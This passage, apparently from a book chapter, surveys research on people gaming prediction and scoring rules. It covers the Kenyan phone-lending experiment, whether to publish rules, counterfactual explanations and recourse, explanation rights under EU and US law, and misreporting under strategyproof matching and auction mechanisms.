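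A designer who chooses a weight of 0.59 will be tempted to raise it, because a weight of 0.74 best fits the resulting data and would cut the error to 0.26 if nobody reacted. But people would react, and repeated retraining would end at 0.68, where the error is 0.32. In *Improving Information*, Frankel and Kartik conclude that a designer should commit to putting less weight on manipulable data than the data seem to call for. They think that search engines and governments that target aid can make such a commitment. In a competitive market such as lending, each firm uses whatever weight fits the current data, and improving accuracy might require government policy or collusion. Publishing the rule can make a commitment easier to keep, because people can see if the designer departs from it.

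The results change if ease of gaming is related to the outcome. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) simulates a case where people who deserve a larger decision also find gaming easier. Gaming is then a useful signal, and the standard rule's error falls from 24.6 to 20.5 when people respond. The strategy-robust rule uses this signal to reduce the error to 10.4. If deserving people find gaming harder, the standard rule's error rises to 80.1 and the robust rule's to 29.5. In either case, the designer has to know about the relationship and can't learn it from an ordinary training set.

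### Measuring the cost of gaming in Kenya

To use the method, a designer needs to know how hard each feature is to change. Björkegren and colleagues measured this in Kenya, where lenders offer small loans through phone apps and score applicants on how they use their phones. By one estimate, 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding in 2018. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans themselves, so they built an app that paid people according to a prediction about them, such as whether they had a high income.

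They worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, and deployed the app to 1,557 adults who owned smartphones. The app recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, including calls, texts, battery levels and which other apps people opened.

In the first stage, the researchers gave each participant a random task each week. In control weeks, the payment did not depend on behaviour, so they could observe what each person normally did. In other weeks, they offered a random reward or penalty for one behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text sent in the evening. Payouts ranged from 50 to 1,000 shillings a week (about $0.50 to $10), though the maximum was 250 shillings until October 2019. Because the amounts were random, the researchers could attribute differences in behaviour to the money.

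People's responses were roughly proportional to the reward, consistent with the model's assumption, although they responded less to penalties. Texts were much easier to change than calls, and outgoing calls were easier than incoming ones. For an average person, the estimated cost was about 2 cents for ten extra texts and 24 cents for ten extra outgoing calls. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could change their behaviour twice as easily as those at the 10th. People who described their technical skills as advanced had an advantage of only 9%, so most of the variation came from things the researchers had not recorded.

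The researchers then fitted two rules for each characteristic that they wanted to predict. The standard rule came from LASSO, a common method that penalises large weights and so drops the less useful features. The robust rule also allowed for gaming. Each used at most three features, so that participants could read it on a small screen. These are the weights for predicting income:

| Behaviour in a week | Cost of changing it, c | Standard weight (cents) | Robust weight (cents) |
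|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing texts | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Incoming texts | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Outgoing calls | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.542 |

The formula predicts that an average person will send about 11 fewer texts (0.395 ÷ 0.035) under the standard rule and about 3 fewer under the robust rule. Differences in gaming ability therefore create less noise under the robust rule. The weight on calls hardly changes because calls are harder to manipulate.

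### What publication cost

In the second stage, from November 2019 to January 2020, participants received payment offers, such as up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were high earners. Other offers concerned intelligence, marital status, technical skills, and numbers of friends or texts. The researchers randomly assigned the characteristic, the type of rule, and whether the participant could see the rule. Those who could see it got the formula in plain words and a screen with sliders for calculating what they would earn. Participants who had seen the rule for a characteristic never later received an offer with a secret rule for it.

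People had little idea what to do when the rule was secret. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the direction it rewarded, compared with 75.4% when it was public.

The researchers measured error as the typical gap, in dollars, between what a rule paid people and what it should have paid them given their true characteristics. More exactly, it is the square root of the average squared gap. The appendix gives these results for all the characteristics together, with standard errors in brackets:

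| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | $3.78 (0.09) | $3.71 (0.06) |
| Published | $4.64 (0.16) | $4.13 (0.10) |

Publishing the standard rule raised its error by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points). An operator that switched from a secret standard rule to a published robust one would see error rise by only 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points). Publishing the robust rule instead of the standard one avoided 59% of the increase, though this share is uncertain (standard error 18.7 points). The robust rule's own error was about 11% higher when published than when secret.

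Of the two published rules, the robust one had 11% lower error, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.021). The results for income alone point the same way, but they come from only 164 weekly observations of published rules and are not statistically significant.

Before publishing a robust rule, an operator can also estimate how much doing so will increase error. From the first stage alone, the model predicted a rise of 9.8%, close to the actual 9.3%. It greatly overestimated the standard rule's error, predicting about $7.80 when the actual figure was $4.64. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works by avoiding features that are prone to gaming, so it may not need precise estimates of how much gaming will occur.

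### How far to trust the figures

The experiment is the best available evidence on this question because people faced actual rules and earned real money. The American Economic Review lists the paper as accepted for publication on its *Forthcoming Articles* page. But the figures have changed between versions. The 2020 draft reported costs of 23% and about 8%, while *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023) reported 17% and 6%.

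The choice of characteristics probably makes gaming look worse than it usually is. The researchers favoured characteristics for which the standard and robust rules differed substantially, a criterion they had not originally planned. They acknowledge that this tends to select rules more sensitive to manipulation. A typical scoring rule might lose less than 23% when published and gain less from the robust method.

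One of the study's checks casts more doubt on the estimated loss of accuracy from publication. It excluded participants who had already earned money in the first stage for changing the same behaviours that their later rule rewarded. Without them, the published robust rule still had a 12% lower error than the published standard one ($4.11 against $4.68). But both rules now had higher errors when secret than when published, at $4.41 for the robust rule and $5.12 for the standard one. The errors for the secret rules are imprecise, with standard errors of $0.27 and $0.45, so they do not establish that publication improves accuracy. Overall, the evidence for the robust rule's advantage is stronger than the evidence for either estimate of the accuracy lost through publication.

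The researchers added about 1,000 people partway through to replace participants who had dropped out, and the appendix gives no overall dropout rate. They analysed only weeks in which a participant accepted the task and uploaded data. People had to accept before seeing their task, so the type of rule cannot have affected that decision, but it could have affected whether they uploaded data afterwards. A power cut and a fault in the app also prevented many uploads in the first two weeks of the second stage, and a server failure made the researchers discard a later week.

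Another problem is that phone use hardly predicted some of the characteristics, explaining about 3% of the variation between people in income and in intelligence. Under the intelligence rule, the correct payment was $10 for participants who scored above the median on a test and nothing for the others. Paying everyone $5 would have given an error of about $5, and the standard rule's error would have been $4.97 without any gaming. When a rule is this weak, even a small percentage increase in error can eliminate its advantage over paying everyone the same amount. A lender with a more informative score has more accuracy to lose, but may still make useful decisions after losing some of it.

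The stakes were small too. Weekly payouts were similar to a typical Kenyan digital loan, but the income rule paid less than a cent for an extra call. Someone who wants a mortgage or a visa would go to much more trouble, and companies might sell help with gaming. The experiment cannot show whether the effort and expense of changing behavior still rise with the square of the change when people have that much to gain.

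Participants faced each rule for only a week, which gave them little time to work out a secret rule or exchange tips. A secret rule that stays in use for years would probably leak, so the experiment may overstate the benefit of secrecy.

All the rules were short weighted sums, and the payment generally rose smoothly with the score. Most lenders use a cut-off instead, which gives people just below it a strong reason to game the rule and everyone else little or none. The 2023 draft extends the method to decision trees, but the field experiment tested only linear rules. It also didn't test whether people can use a published rule with hundreds of features. Even with three features, the researchers had to replace "0.3 shillings per text" with "3 shillings per 10 texts" because people in focus groups had trouble with decimals.

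### Cheaper ways to make a rule robust

Few organisations will run a six-month experiment before publishing a rule. An obvious shortcut is to drop the features that are easiest to change. Björkegren and colleagues used their model to predict how well this would work for published rules:

| Published rule | Error for income | Error for intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.876 | $4.988 |
| Standard, using only the harder half of the features | $3.602 | $4.991 |
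| Robust, with costs from a survey | $3.644 | $4.989 |
| Robust, with costs from the experiment | $3.591 | $4.975 |

For income, dropping the half of the features that are easier to change achieves nearly all of the gain. For intelligence, doing so loses useful information and performs slightly worse than the standard rule. An operator would still need to know which features are hard to change, but less precisely than the full method requires.

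The survey asked 171 people, 13 of them experts and the rest online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to each reward. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the experimental results, yet using them removed most of the predicted damage for income. One respondent pointed out that if a reward per second exceeded the price of a call, people could phone a friend and leave the line open all day.

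Retraining is another option, but the operator would have to know when to stop. In simulations based on the Kenyan estimates, about four rounds of retraining brought a standard rule close to the robust one. Further rounds made it worse, and the rule for predicting intelligence eventually did worse than it had before any retraining.

An organisation that does run an experiment may need less data than the Kenyan team collected. The team observed each person for many weeks, but lenders often see an applicant only once. When the researchers repeated their estimates using one randomly chosen week per person, the results averaged across samples correlated at 0.9987 with the originals, although any single sample was noisier. The method can also start from a rule that people are already gaming, if the operator varies the weights at random.

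### When secrecy makes a rule less accurate

In the main Kenyan results, both rules were more accurate when they were secret. But a cut-off rule can be more accurate when it is published. In the earlier lender example, there is one applicant at every score. Applicants repay if they start at 600 or above, and each can add up to 30 points. The table compares cut-offs of 600 and 630.

| What applicants believe | Errors with a cut-off of 600 | Errors with a cut-off of 630 |
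|---|---|---|
| They know the cut-off | 30 | 0 |
| They have no idea and do nothing | 0 | 30 |
| They all think it is 620 | 10 | 30 |
| They all think it is 640 | 0 | 10 |

Secrecy protects a lender that has not allowed for gaming, but it hurts one that has, because the 630 cut-off works only if good borrowers know what score they need. If they all believe the cut-off is 629, they stop one point short, and the lender refuses all 30 who started between 600 and 629.

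In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Ganesh Ghalme and colleagues call this difference the price of opacity:

Price of opacity = error when people must guess the rule − error when they know it

For the 630 cut-off, the price of opacity is 30 errors if people guess 620 and 10 if they guess 640. Ghalme and colleagues give a condition under which this price is always positive for a rule designed to withstand gaming. When the condition holds, the operator should publish the rule. In the main Kenyan results, the price was negative even for the robust rule, at $3.71 − $4.13 = −$0.42. A likely reason is that pay rose gradually with the score, so people who guessed wrongly received only slightly more or less money. With a cut-off, a good borrower who narrowly misses it is refused.

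Uncertainty about a rule does not necessarily deter people from gaming it, either. Björkegren and colleagues point out that if a rule is linear and people care only about their average gain, they respond to what they think each weight is on average. Someone who thinks a call is equally likely to earn nothing or 2 cents will make as many extra calls as someone who knows it earns 1 cent. Secrecy reduces gaming in this model if people dislike risk, but it works by keeping them unsure how the operator judges them.

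Publishing a rule can also change what people invest in. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2023), by Qiaochu Wang and colleagues, compares a firm's results with and without disclosure. Suppose an employer has ten able applicants and ten less able ones. Only the able ones happen to hold a certain certificate, though anyone could get it at almost no cost and earning it teaches nothing. While the rule is secret, the employer can use the certificate to identify the able applicants.

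If the employer publishes the rule, everyone gets the certificate and it becomes useless. The employer must look for something else, such as a demanding course that makes people better at the job. If the job is worth 4 to an applicant, and the burden of taking the course is 2 for able applicants and 5 for the others, only the able ones take it. The employer hires the same ten people as before, but they are now better trained.

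Those ten are each 2 worse off than under the secret rule, and the others have gained nothing. Wang and colleagues find more generally that disclosure can help the firm even when its secret rule relies mainly on features that are very easy to change, but that it does not always help the people subject to the rule. Their argument requires a useful feature that the firm can switch to. The Kenyan experiment had none, since making more calls does not raise anyone's income.

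### Publishing part of the rule

An operator can also reveal only part of a rule. Lee Cohen and colleagues study this choice in *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024). In their model, people start with shared beliefs about which rule is in use, and the operator may truthfully narrow the possibilities. They show that revealing part of the rule can improve accuracy, even though it makes gaming easier.

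Suppose a lender uses a cut-off of 615, and applicants think it is equally likely to be 600, 615 or 630. As before, a loan is worth 3 and each extra point costs 0.1.

| What the lender announces | Good borrowers refused | Bad loans |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 0 |
| The cut-off is not 600 | 0 | 0 |
| The cut-off is 615 | 0 | 15 |

If the lender says nothing, people who start between 600 and 604 think they have one chance in three. Going up to 615 would raise that to two in three, a gain worth 1 to them, but would cost them more than 1. So they stay where they are, and the lender refuses them.

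If the lender rules out 600 as the cutoff, a person at 600 can pay 1.5 to reach 615 for an even chance of a loan worth 3. That just breaks even, so the person goes ahead. Someone at 599 would have to pay 1.6 for the same chance, so they don't try. Full disclosure doubles the value of reaching 615, so the 15 bad borrowers who start between 585 and 599 also try.

This result depends on applicants' beliefs, which a lender can rarely measure. Applicants who start between 615 and 629 already qualify, but may waste money reaching 630 in case they need it. Once applicants compare results, they will discover that the cut-off is 615, and the 15 bad loans will return. Cohen and colleagues also find that working out the best response to partial information can be computationally intractable, although linear rules are easier. A lender that is free to choose its cut-off could instead set it at 630 and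 publish it, which leads to no errors in this example and does not rely on keeping applicants unsure.

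## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

Even when a lender publishes its rule, a refused applicant may need to know how it applies to her. The lender's explanation also gives applicants an incentive to act. If the lender tells them that their debts were too high, some will pay off debts before they apply again. Whether this helps them or the lender depends on exactly what the lender told them.

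### Counterfactuals and recommended actions

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in a person's data that would have changed the decision, such as "With 200 less debt, you would have got the loan." König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, define it as the nearest set of features that the model accepts:

Counterfactual explanation = the x′ with the lowest cost(x, x′) among those that the model accepts

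Here x stands for the person's present features, and the cost measures how hard it is to get from x to x′.

Suppose a bank lends to anyone with at least 600 points, and Petra has 580. Every 10 of debt she pays off adds 1 point, every extra 100 in monthly income adds 10, and each year in the same job adds 5. The bank could truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with 200 less debt, or with 200 more in monthly income. But if Petra gets the extra income by changing jobs, she loses the 20 points for her four years in the old one, so she still has 580 and the bank refuses her again.

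A recommended action is something the person can do, chosen with its side effects taken into account. König and colleagues distinguish two kinds of recommendation. Causal recourse is the easiest action that will probably get the person accepted, while improvement-focused recourse is the easiest action that will probably make her qualified, for example able to repay.

### When a true explanation does harm

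An explanation can mislead even when a change has no side effects. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (Vo, Chau and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from car insurance. In a version of it, an insurer gives each driver a risk score and charges the square of the score, so Rafael, whose score is 5, pays 25. The insurer explains that, at his score, the premium falls at a rate of 10 per point. This is true, because the slope of x² at 5 is 2 × 5 = 10, but the slope gets flatter as the score falls.

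| Points Rafael removes | Cost to him | Saving he expects | Actual saving | Actual net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | 20 | 16 | −2 |
| 3 | 27 | 30 | 21 | −6 |
| 4 | 48 | 40 | 24 | −24 |

Rafael removes three points because he expects to gain 30 − 27 = 3. He ends up 6 worse off than if he had changed nothing.

The insurer gave Rafael a local approximation, a simple formula that matches the model near one person's data. LIME, a popular explanation method, also produces formulas of this kind. Vo and colleagues prove that a local approximation can be safe for people with any pattern of costs only if

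Improvement it implies ≤ actual improvement

for every change that would really improve the person's result. If it overstates even one improvement, someone with the wrong costs will lose by acting on it. Meeting the condition does not guarantee safety, since the formula could still imply a gain from a change that makes the result worse.

Other methods score how much each feature contributed to a prediction, but these scores are even harder to act on. In another of Vo and colleagues' examples, a customer can lower a prediction by raising one feature. SHAP, the best-known of these methods, gives that feature a score of −3 or 12, depending only on how widely the feature varies among other customers.

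If the insurer had instead told Rafael that he would pay 4 if he lowered his score to 2, he would have compared the saving of 21 with the cost of 27 and left his score unchanged. An explanation that states both an action and its result can't cause him a loss, as long as he takes the action only when the result is worth the cost.

Vo and colleagues also prove that a decision-maker who wants to avoid harm needs no kind of explanation other than a recommended change. If a harmless explanation would lead a person to make a change, the decision-maker can recommend that change instead. The reasoning resembles the revelation principle, in which a clerk bids for people as they would have bid themselves. The proof assumes that people with the same recorded features respond in the same way to the same explanation. Otherwise, three drivers with different costs might respond to a formula in three different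 ways, but they could only follow or ignore a single recommendation. An insurer can reduce this problem by first asking customers whether they would prefer a driving course or a tracking device in the car.

The guarantee holds only if people know how burdensome a change would be for them, consider no changes except the recommended one, and find that the model still gives the stated result when they return. Advice that is too burdensome for anyone to follow also counts as harmless.

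Vo and colleagues simulated 100 people responding to a sharply curved model. LIME led 95% of them to make themselves worse off, and another kind of local approximation misled 49%. Recommended actions harmed nobody, even when the researchers chose them at random, but this follows from how the simulated people decide. The other percentages depend on the curve and are weak evidence of how often real explanations mislead people.

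### Which advice a lender would choose

Several changes may be worthwhile for an applicant, and the lender decides which one to mention. *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2020) models this as a Stackelberg game. The lender moves first by choosing its rule and a list of profiles, or sets of features, that it promises to accept. It tells each refused applicant about one profile on the list, and the applicant changes to match it if the loan is worth at least as much as the change costs. The lender limits how many profiles are on the list because someone who collected enough explanations could work out the whole rule.

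The lender's aim is to maximise

Average of (chance of repayment − γ), counting refused applicants as zero

where γ is what each loan costs the lender, as a share of what it earns when the borrower repays. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez give an example with γ = 0.1, which looks like this for 100 applicants who each value a loan at 1:

| Profile | Applicants | Chance of repayment | Cost of reaching the strong profile |
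|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10 | 100% | 0 |
| Middling | 80 | 50% | 0.3 |
| Weak | 10 | 40% | 0.4 |

If the lender accepts only the strong profile and tells everyone else how to reach it, all 90 of them do so, and the lender's average is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If the lender also lists the middling profile, it must accept the 80 people who already fit that profile, and they have no reason to change. The average falls to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5.

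The applicants would prefer the longer list. Everyone gets a loan either way, but the applicants bear a total cost of 28 with the short list and 4 with the longer one. The lender would have made money on the 80 middling applicants as they were, and refuses them only to make them improve.

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez argue that such demanding advice probably leaves people better off in the long run. They describe a student with a credit card whose risk of default is 16%. The easiest advice for her to follow is to cut her monthly bill by about $150 and have no more than two months of high spending in six, which lowers the risk to 13%. The advice that is best for the bank is to cut the bill by about $400 and have only one such month, which lowers it to 11%. In the model she would follow either, but the researchers assumed how hard the changes would be for her instead of asking her.

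Finding the best list is NP-hard. For a fixed rule, however, the lender can build a list by repeatedly adding the profile that helps most, which guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result. If the lender also chooses the rule, a randomised version of this method guarantees about 37%.

In simulations with records of LendingClub loans and credit-card customers, these methods earned the lender more than advice chosen to be easiest for applicants to follow. But in the credit-card data, the list gave no useful advice to people over 60, who were a small group. Reserving places on the list for each age group spread the improvement more evenly.

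These results assume that a person who reaches a new profile becomes as likely to repay as the people who already had it. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez acknowledge that this is often false.

### When many people follow the same advice

Advice on how to qualify for a loan can stop working if following it does not make people more reliable borrowers. As in the earlier retraining example, a lender may raise its cut-off once unreliable borrowers have learned to reach it, and then refuse an applicant who has gained the points she was told she needed.

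König and colleagues describe a company whose model selects programmers for interview if they have a master's degree or are very active on GitHub, a website for sharing code. A rejected applicant could raise her activity with a tool that posts automatically every day. If many people do this, activity no longer indicates skill, and the model stops using it once retrained. Advising her to get a degree is safer, because studying for one teaches people to program.

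Advice is performatively valid if the retrained model still accepts everyone who has the features that the old model accepted. König and colleagues prove that this can fail for only two reasons, assuming that no hidden factor influences several of the variables at once:

- The advice changes a sign of quality, such as GitHub activity, and not a cause of it.
- The decision or the advice depends on such a sign, even if the advice itself is to change a cause.

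As an example of the second problem, suppose 55% of people with degrees are qualified, and the company invites anyone whose chance of being qualified is at least 50%. It refuses people who have neither a degree nor any GitHub activity, none of whom are qualified, and advises them to get a degree. Only 18% of those who follow the advice become qualified. If the new data contain 400 people who already had degrees and 200 who followed the advice, 220 + 36 = 256 of the 600 are qualified. That is 43%, below the cutoff, so after retraining its model the company refuses everyone with a degree, including the original 400.

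König and colleagues retrained models on data in which a third of the cases were people who had followed advice. In a simulation based on college-admissions records, retraining lowered the acceptance rate by nearly 80% for people who had followed counterfactual explanations or causal recourse. The rate did not change for people who had followed improvement-focused recourse, either in this simulation or in any of the artificial settings. The researchers had deliberately made the sign of quality easier to change than the cause, so counterfactual explanations and causal recourse recommended changing the sign. The fall would be smaller where causes are just as easy to change.

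König and colleagues advise decision-makers to recommend only changes that improve people's qualifications. A lender that does not know what makes people repay could still promise, for a fixed period, to approve applicants who follow its advice, though it would then make some bad loans.

### How people respond when they see the weights

A lender could also show applicants how much each feature counts and let them decide what to change. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) tested how well people use this information, with 100 participants recruited online under quotas to match the US population on education and gender. Each participant advised an imaginary family member on how to divide ten hours of preparation among the parts of a college application, which an AI system would score. A bar chart showed the true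 weight of each part.

Participants saw either two parts (a résumé and a cover letter) or four (those two plus an interview and a LinkedIn profile). The parts' weights were either similar or very different. Each of the first four hours spent on a part added 5 points to its score, each of the next four added 2.5, and each hour after that added 1.

When the two weights were very different, the best answer was eight hours on the résumé and two on the letter. If the résumé has a weight of 3/4, a fifth hour on it adds 2.5 × 3/4 = 1.875 to the total, while a first hour on the letter adds only 5 × 1/4 = 1.25. After eight hours, another hour on the résumé would add only 0.75, so the last two hours are better spent on the letter.

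| Task | Participants | Gave a best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two parts, similar weights | 27 | 21 |
| Four parts, similar weights | 25 | 14 |
| Two parts, different weights | 24 | 5 |
| Four parts, different weights | 24 | 1 |

When the weights differed, participants spent too much time on the least important part and too little on the most important. The shortfall averaged 2.1 hours with two parts and 4.1 hours with four. In the hardest task, 18 of the 24 participants put time into the LinkedIn profile, although any time there was wasted.

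Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that people underestimate large weights and overestimate small ones. The results fit this explanation, but some participants may have read the chart correctly and struggled with the arithmetic. The tasks with similar weights were also easier to get right. With two parts, any answer that put no more than six hours into either one counted as best, so someone who always divided the time equally would pass. The study also had no group without the chart, so it can't show whether seeing the weights helped.

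Some of the mistakes may also have made little difference to the score. With a weight of 3/4 on the résumé, someone who divides the time six to four instead of eight to two gains 23.75 points instead of 25. But near a cut-off, even a small shortfall can turn an acceptance into a refusal.

Such mistakes can help or hurt the decision-maker. A lender avoids bad loans if the people who stop short of the cut-off are mostly unqualified, but it loses good customers if they are mostly good borrowers who needed a few more points. Ebrahimi and colleagues show that this loss can remain even when the lender knows about the bias and adjusts its rule.

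People who misjudge the weights are worse off if the lender's rule stays the same, because some waste effort and others miss a loan they could have had. They can gain if the lender adjusts the rule. In one simulation, qualified applicants did better as a group when everyone was biased than when everyone was fully rational. Telling people what result an action would have would spare them the calculation, but the study did not test whether they would then choose better.

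### What the law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on what explanation the GDPR requires for such decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When the customer asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, but refused to say more, citing trade secrets.

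The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that claims the information contains trade secrets must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

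Telling people what would have changed a decision helps them improve their result only if they can change the data in question. In the Austrian case, a court-appointed expert listed date of birth, address and sex among the data that might have gone into the score. If the customer learned that she would have passed had she been ten years older, she couldn't use that to improve her score, but she could use it to challenge the decision. The CJEU described enabling such challenges as the main purpose of the right to an explanation.

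Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, even if a human makes the final decision. A person seriously affected by such a decision can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The article does not require the decision-maker to say what change would lead to a different result, so an explanation can comply without giving the person anything to act on.

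Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In June the European Parliament adopted amendments to the Act, which *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues mainly provide more time. The deadline for most of the high-risk systems in this category is now 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). It is less clear whether the right to an explanation has also been delayed, because it depends on the Act's definition of these systems but is in a different chapter from the main duties for them. A refused borrower may therefore not be able to use it before that date.

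In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives people who are refused credit the right to know the specific main reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. According to the official commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against them. If the lender used a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it.

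People receive these notices without having to bring a case, and the notices often include something they can change. But the lender doesn't have to say how large a change would be enough. Petra's notice could read "excessive obligations in relation to income", one of the reasons on the regulation's sample form. She would know that her debts had counted against her, but not that paying off 200 would get her the loan.

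## Making a mechanism that people understand and trust

A refused borrower needs to know what to change, and someone who ranks schools or bids in an auction needs to know what to report. Under a strategyproof rule, the best report is the truth, but the rule protects only people who realise this. Boston changed its school-assignment rule partly to protect families who did not strategize, yet a family that misreports its preferences to gain an advantage under the new rule can still lose a place it wanted.

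### People who misreport when honesty is best

Researchers can rarely observe people's true preferences, so they look for misreporting in rankings that almost nobody could sincerely hold. Israeli graduate programmes in psychology have admitted students through a form of deferred acceptance since 2014. Some programmes offer the same place with and without a scholarship, and applicants rank the two versions separately. Because the scholarship is prestigious and unconditional, an applicant who ranks the unfunded version higher, or lists only that version, is almost certainly misreporting their preferences.

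Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, found that applicants misranked funding in 137 of the 704 lists where they could have done so, or 19.5%. The organisers had told applicants in every email and letter that a false list could only hurt them. Applicants whom no programme would admit were more than twice as likely as the rest to misrank funding. When asked why, people mostly said that their chances were slim or that they hoped to improve their odds of admission, but under deferred acceptance, asking for a scholarship does not reduce anyone's odds.

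Of the 130 applicants who misranked funding, between 3 and 10 lost it as a result, since most would not have won a scholarship anyway. Other mistakes, such as failing to put a favourite programme first, can't be detected from the lists and may have done more harm.

The losses are clearer in Hungary, where about 100,000 people a year apply to university through a central system and can request a tuition waiver at no extra charge. Shorrer and Sóvágó (2023), in *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, find that 11% of applicants don't request one. Between 12.3% and 18.7% of these applicants, or about 14 to 21 of every 1,000 people who apply, lost money as a result, $6,600 on average.

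Applicants with lower grades made this mistake more often, but so did those from richer families, according to an earlier version, *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* (2018). The unclaimed waivers went to students who were poorer on average. Misunderstanding a rule therefore does not always hurt the disadvantaged most, but a designer can't count on richer applicants to make the mistakes. The same version shows that people make more mistakes when their chances are lower. After the government cut the number of waivers in some subjects in 2012, mistakes in applications to those subjects more than quadrupled.

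Deferred acceptance has long matched American medical graduates to hospitals, so they have decades of advice to draw on. Even so, 17% of those surveyed in *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Rees-Jones, 2016) said their list did not show their true preferences. Only 5% gave strategic reasons. Many of the others mentioned family or location, and may have ranked hospitals honestly once they took everything into account.

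Surveys can also miss misreporting. In Israel, only 29 of the 53 surveyed applicants who had misranked funding admitted it. An experiment with real payments avoids this problem. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) describes one by Rees-Jones and Skowronek, in which 23% of medical students who had just been through the match submitted untruthful lists under the same algorithm.

People may also misreport for reasons other than confusion. Someone who hates disappointment may prefer not to ask for a scholarship she expects to be refused, and economists have modelled this as loss aversion. Loss aversion would explain why people with poor prospects misreport most, but not why some of them think a false list improves their chances. The distinction matters to the designer because a clearer explanation can correct a false belief but will not remove the fear of being turned down.

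### Rules that make honesty obvious

Some strategyproof rules are easier to recognize as strategyproof than others. In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Li (2017) compares the sealed second-price auction with an ascending auction, where the price rises until only one bidder is left. In both, each bidder's best strategy is to set their limit at what the item is worth to them.

Ana values the painting at 10 and might wonder about bidding 11 in the sealed auction. If she compares the best outcome of bidding 11, which is winning at a very low price, say 1, and gaining 9, with the worst outcome of bidding 10, which is losing and gaining nothing, 11 looks tempting. To see that it is a bad idea, she has to go through the rival bids case by case and notice that whenever 11 wins at a price of 1, a bid of 10 does too.

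In the ascending auction she needs no such reasoning. When the price is 6, quitting gives her nothing, and staying in until 10 gives her nothing at worst. When the price reaches 12, staying in can only lose her money. Li calls a strategy obviously dominant if, from the first point where it and an alternative part ways,

best possible result of the alternative ≤ worst possible result of the strategy

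A mechanism is obviously strategyproof if, at any point where a participant could first depart from honesty, the worst outcome from staying honest is at least as good as the best outcome from departing. Li proves that a strategy passes this test exactly when a person can recognise it as dominant without reasoning case by case. Such a mechanism also requires less trust in the operator, who needs to make only promises that each participant could catch them breaking.

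Li tested the idea on 144 students at Ohio State University, in groups of four. Some groups played sealed-bid auctions and others played ascending auctions, with values assigned by the experimenter. In another task, the students divided four cash prizes, with priority drawn at random. They either submitted ranked lists in advance or took turns picking from the remaining prizes. A later version of this task, with 404 new participants, had prizes twelve times as large and only one round.

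| Measure | Sealed bids or lists | Ascending price or taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the auction price, rounds 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Average error in the auction price, rounds 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Prize rounds with a different result from honest play | 36% | 7% |
| The same, with one round and larger prizes | 40% | 8% |

The errors under sealed bids were large compared with the roughly $4 that an auction winner would have earned on average if everyone had played well. Practice reduced the errors but did not close the gap. The prize task is especially informative because it only required ranking four known sums of money from highest to lowest, yet 29% of the lists were wrong. The most common error was to put the second-best prize first.

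Hassidim and colleagues reanalysed these lists and estimated that a student with the lowest priority was about three times as likely to misreport as the same student would have been with the highest. Priorities were assigned at random, so the pattern cannot be due to weaker students drawing worse positions. It suggests that people try to game the mechanism when they expect to lose.

Bidders in the ascending format also see the price and their remaining rivals during the auction, and some of the format's advantage may come from this presentation. In *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*, Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch find that what bidders learn from feedback depends heavily on how the organiser presents it, even when the content is the same. An obviously strategyproof version also does not always help. In an experiment on rationing a divisible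 good, one such rule did no better than asking people directly how much they wanted.

A more serious limit is that many useful rules have no obviously strategyproof version. Li proves this for top trading cycles with three or more people, and other economists prove it for deferred acceptance, except under unusual priorities. A school district that wants either rule has to keep the lists and find a better way to explain them.

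### Describing the rule so that its honesty shows

School districts usually explain deferred acceptance by going through its rounds of applications and rejections. A parent can follow every step without seeing why it is safe to be honest. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, propose describing the same rule to one student at a time, in two steps:

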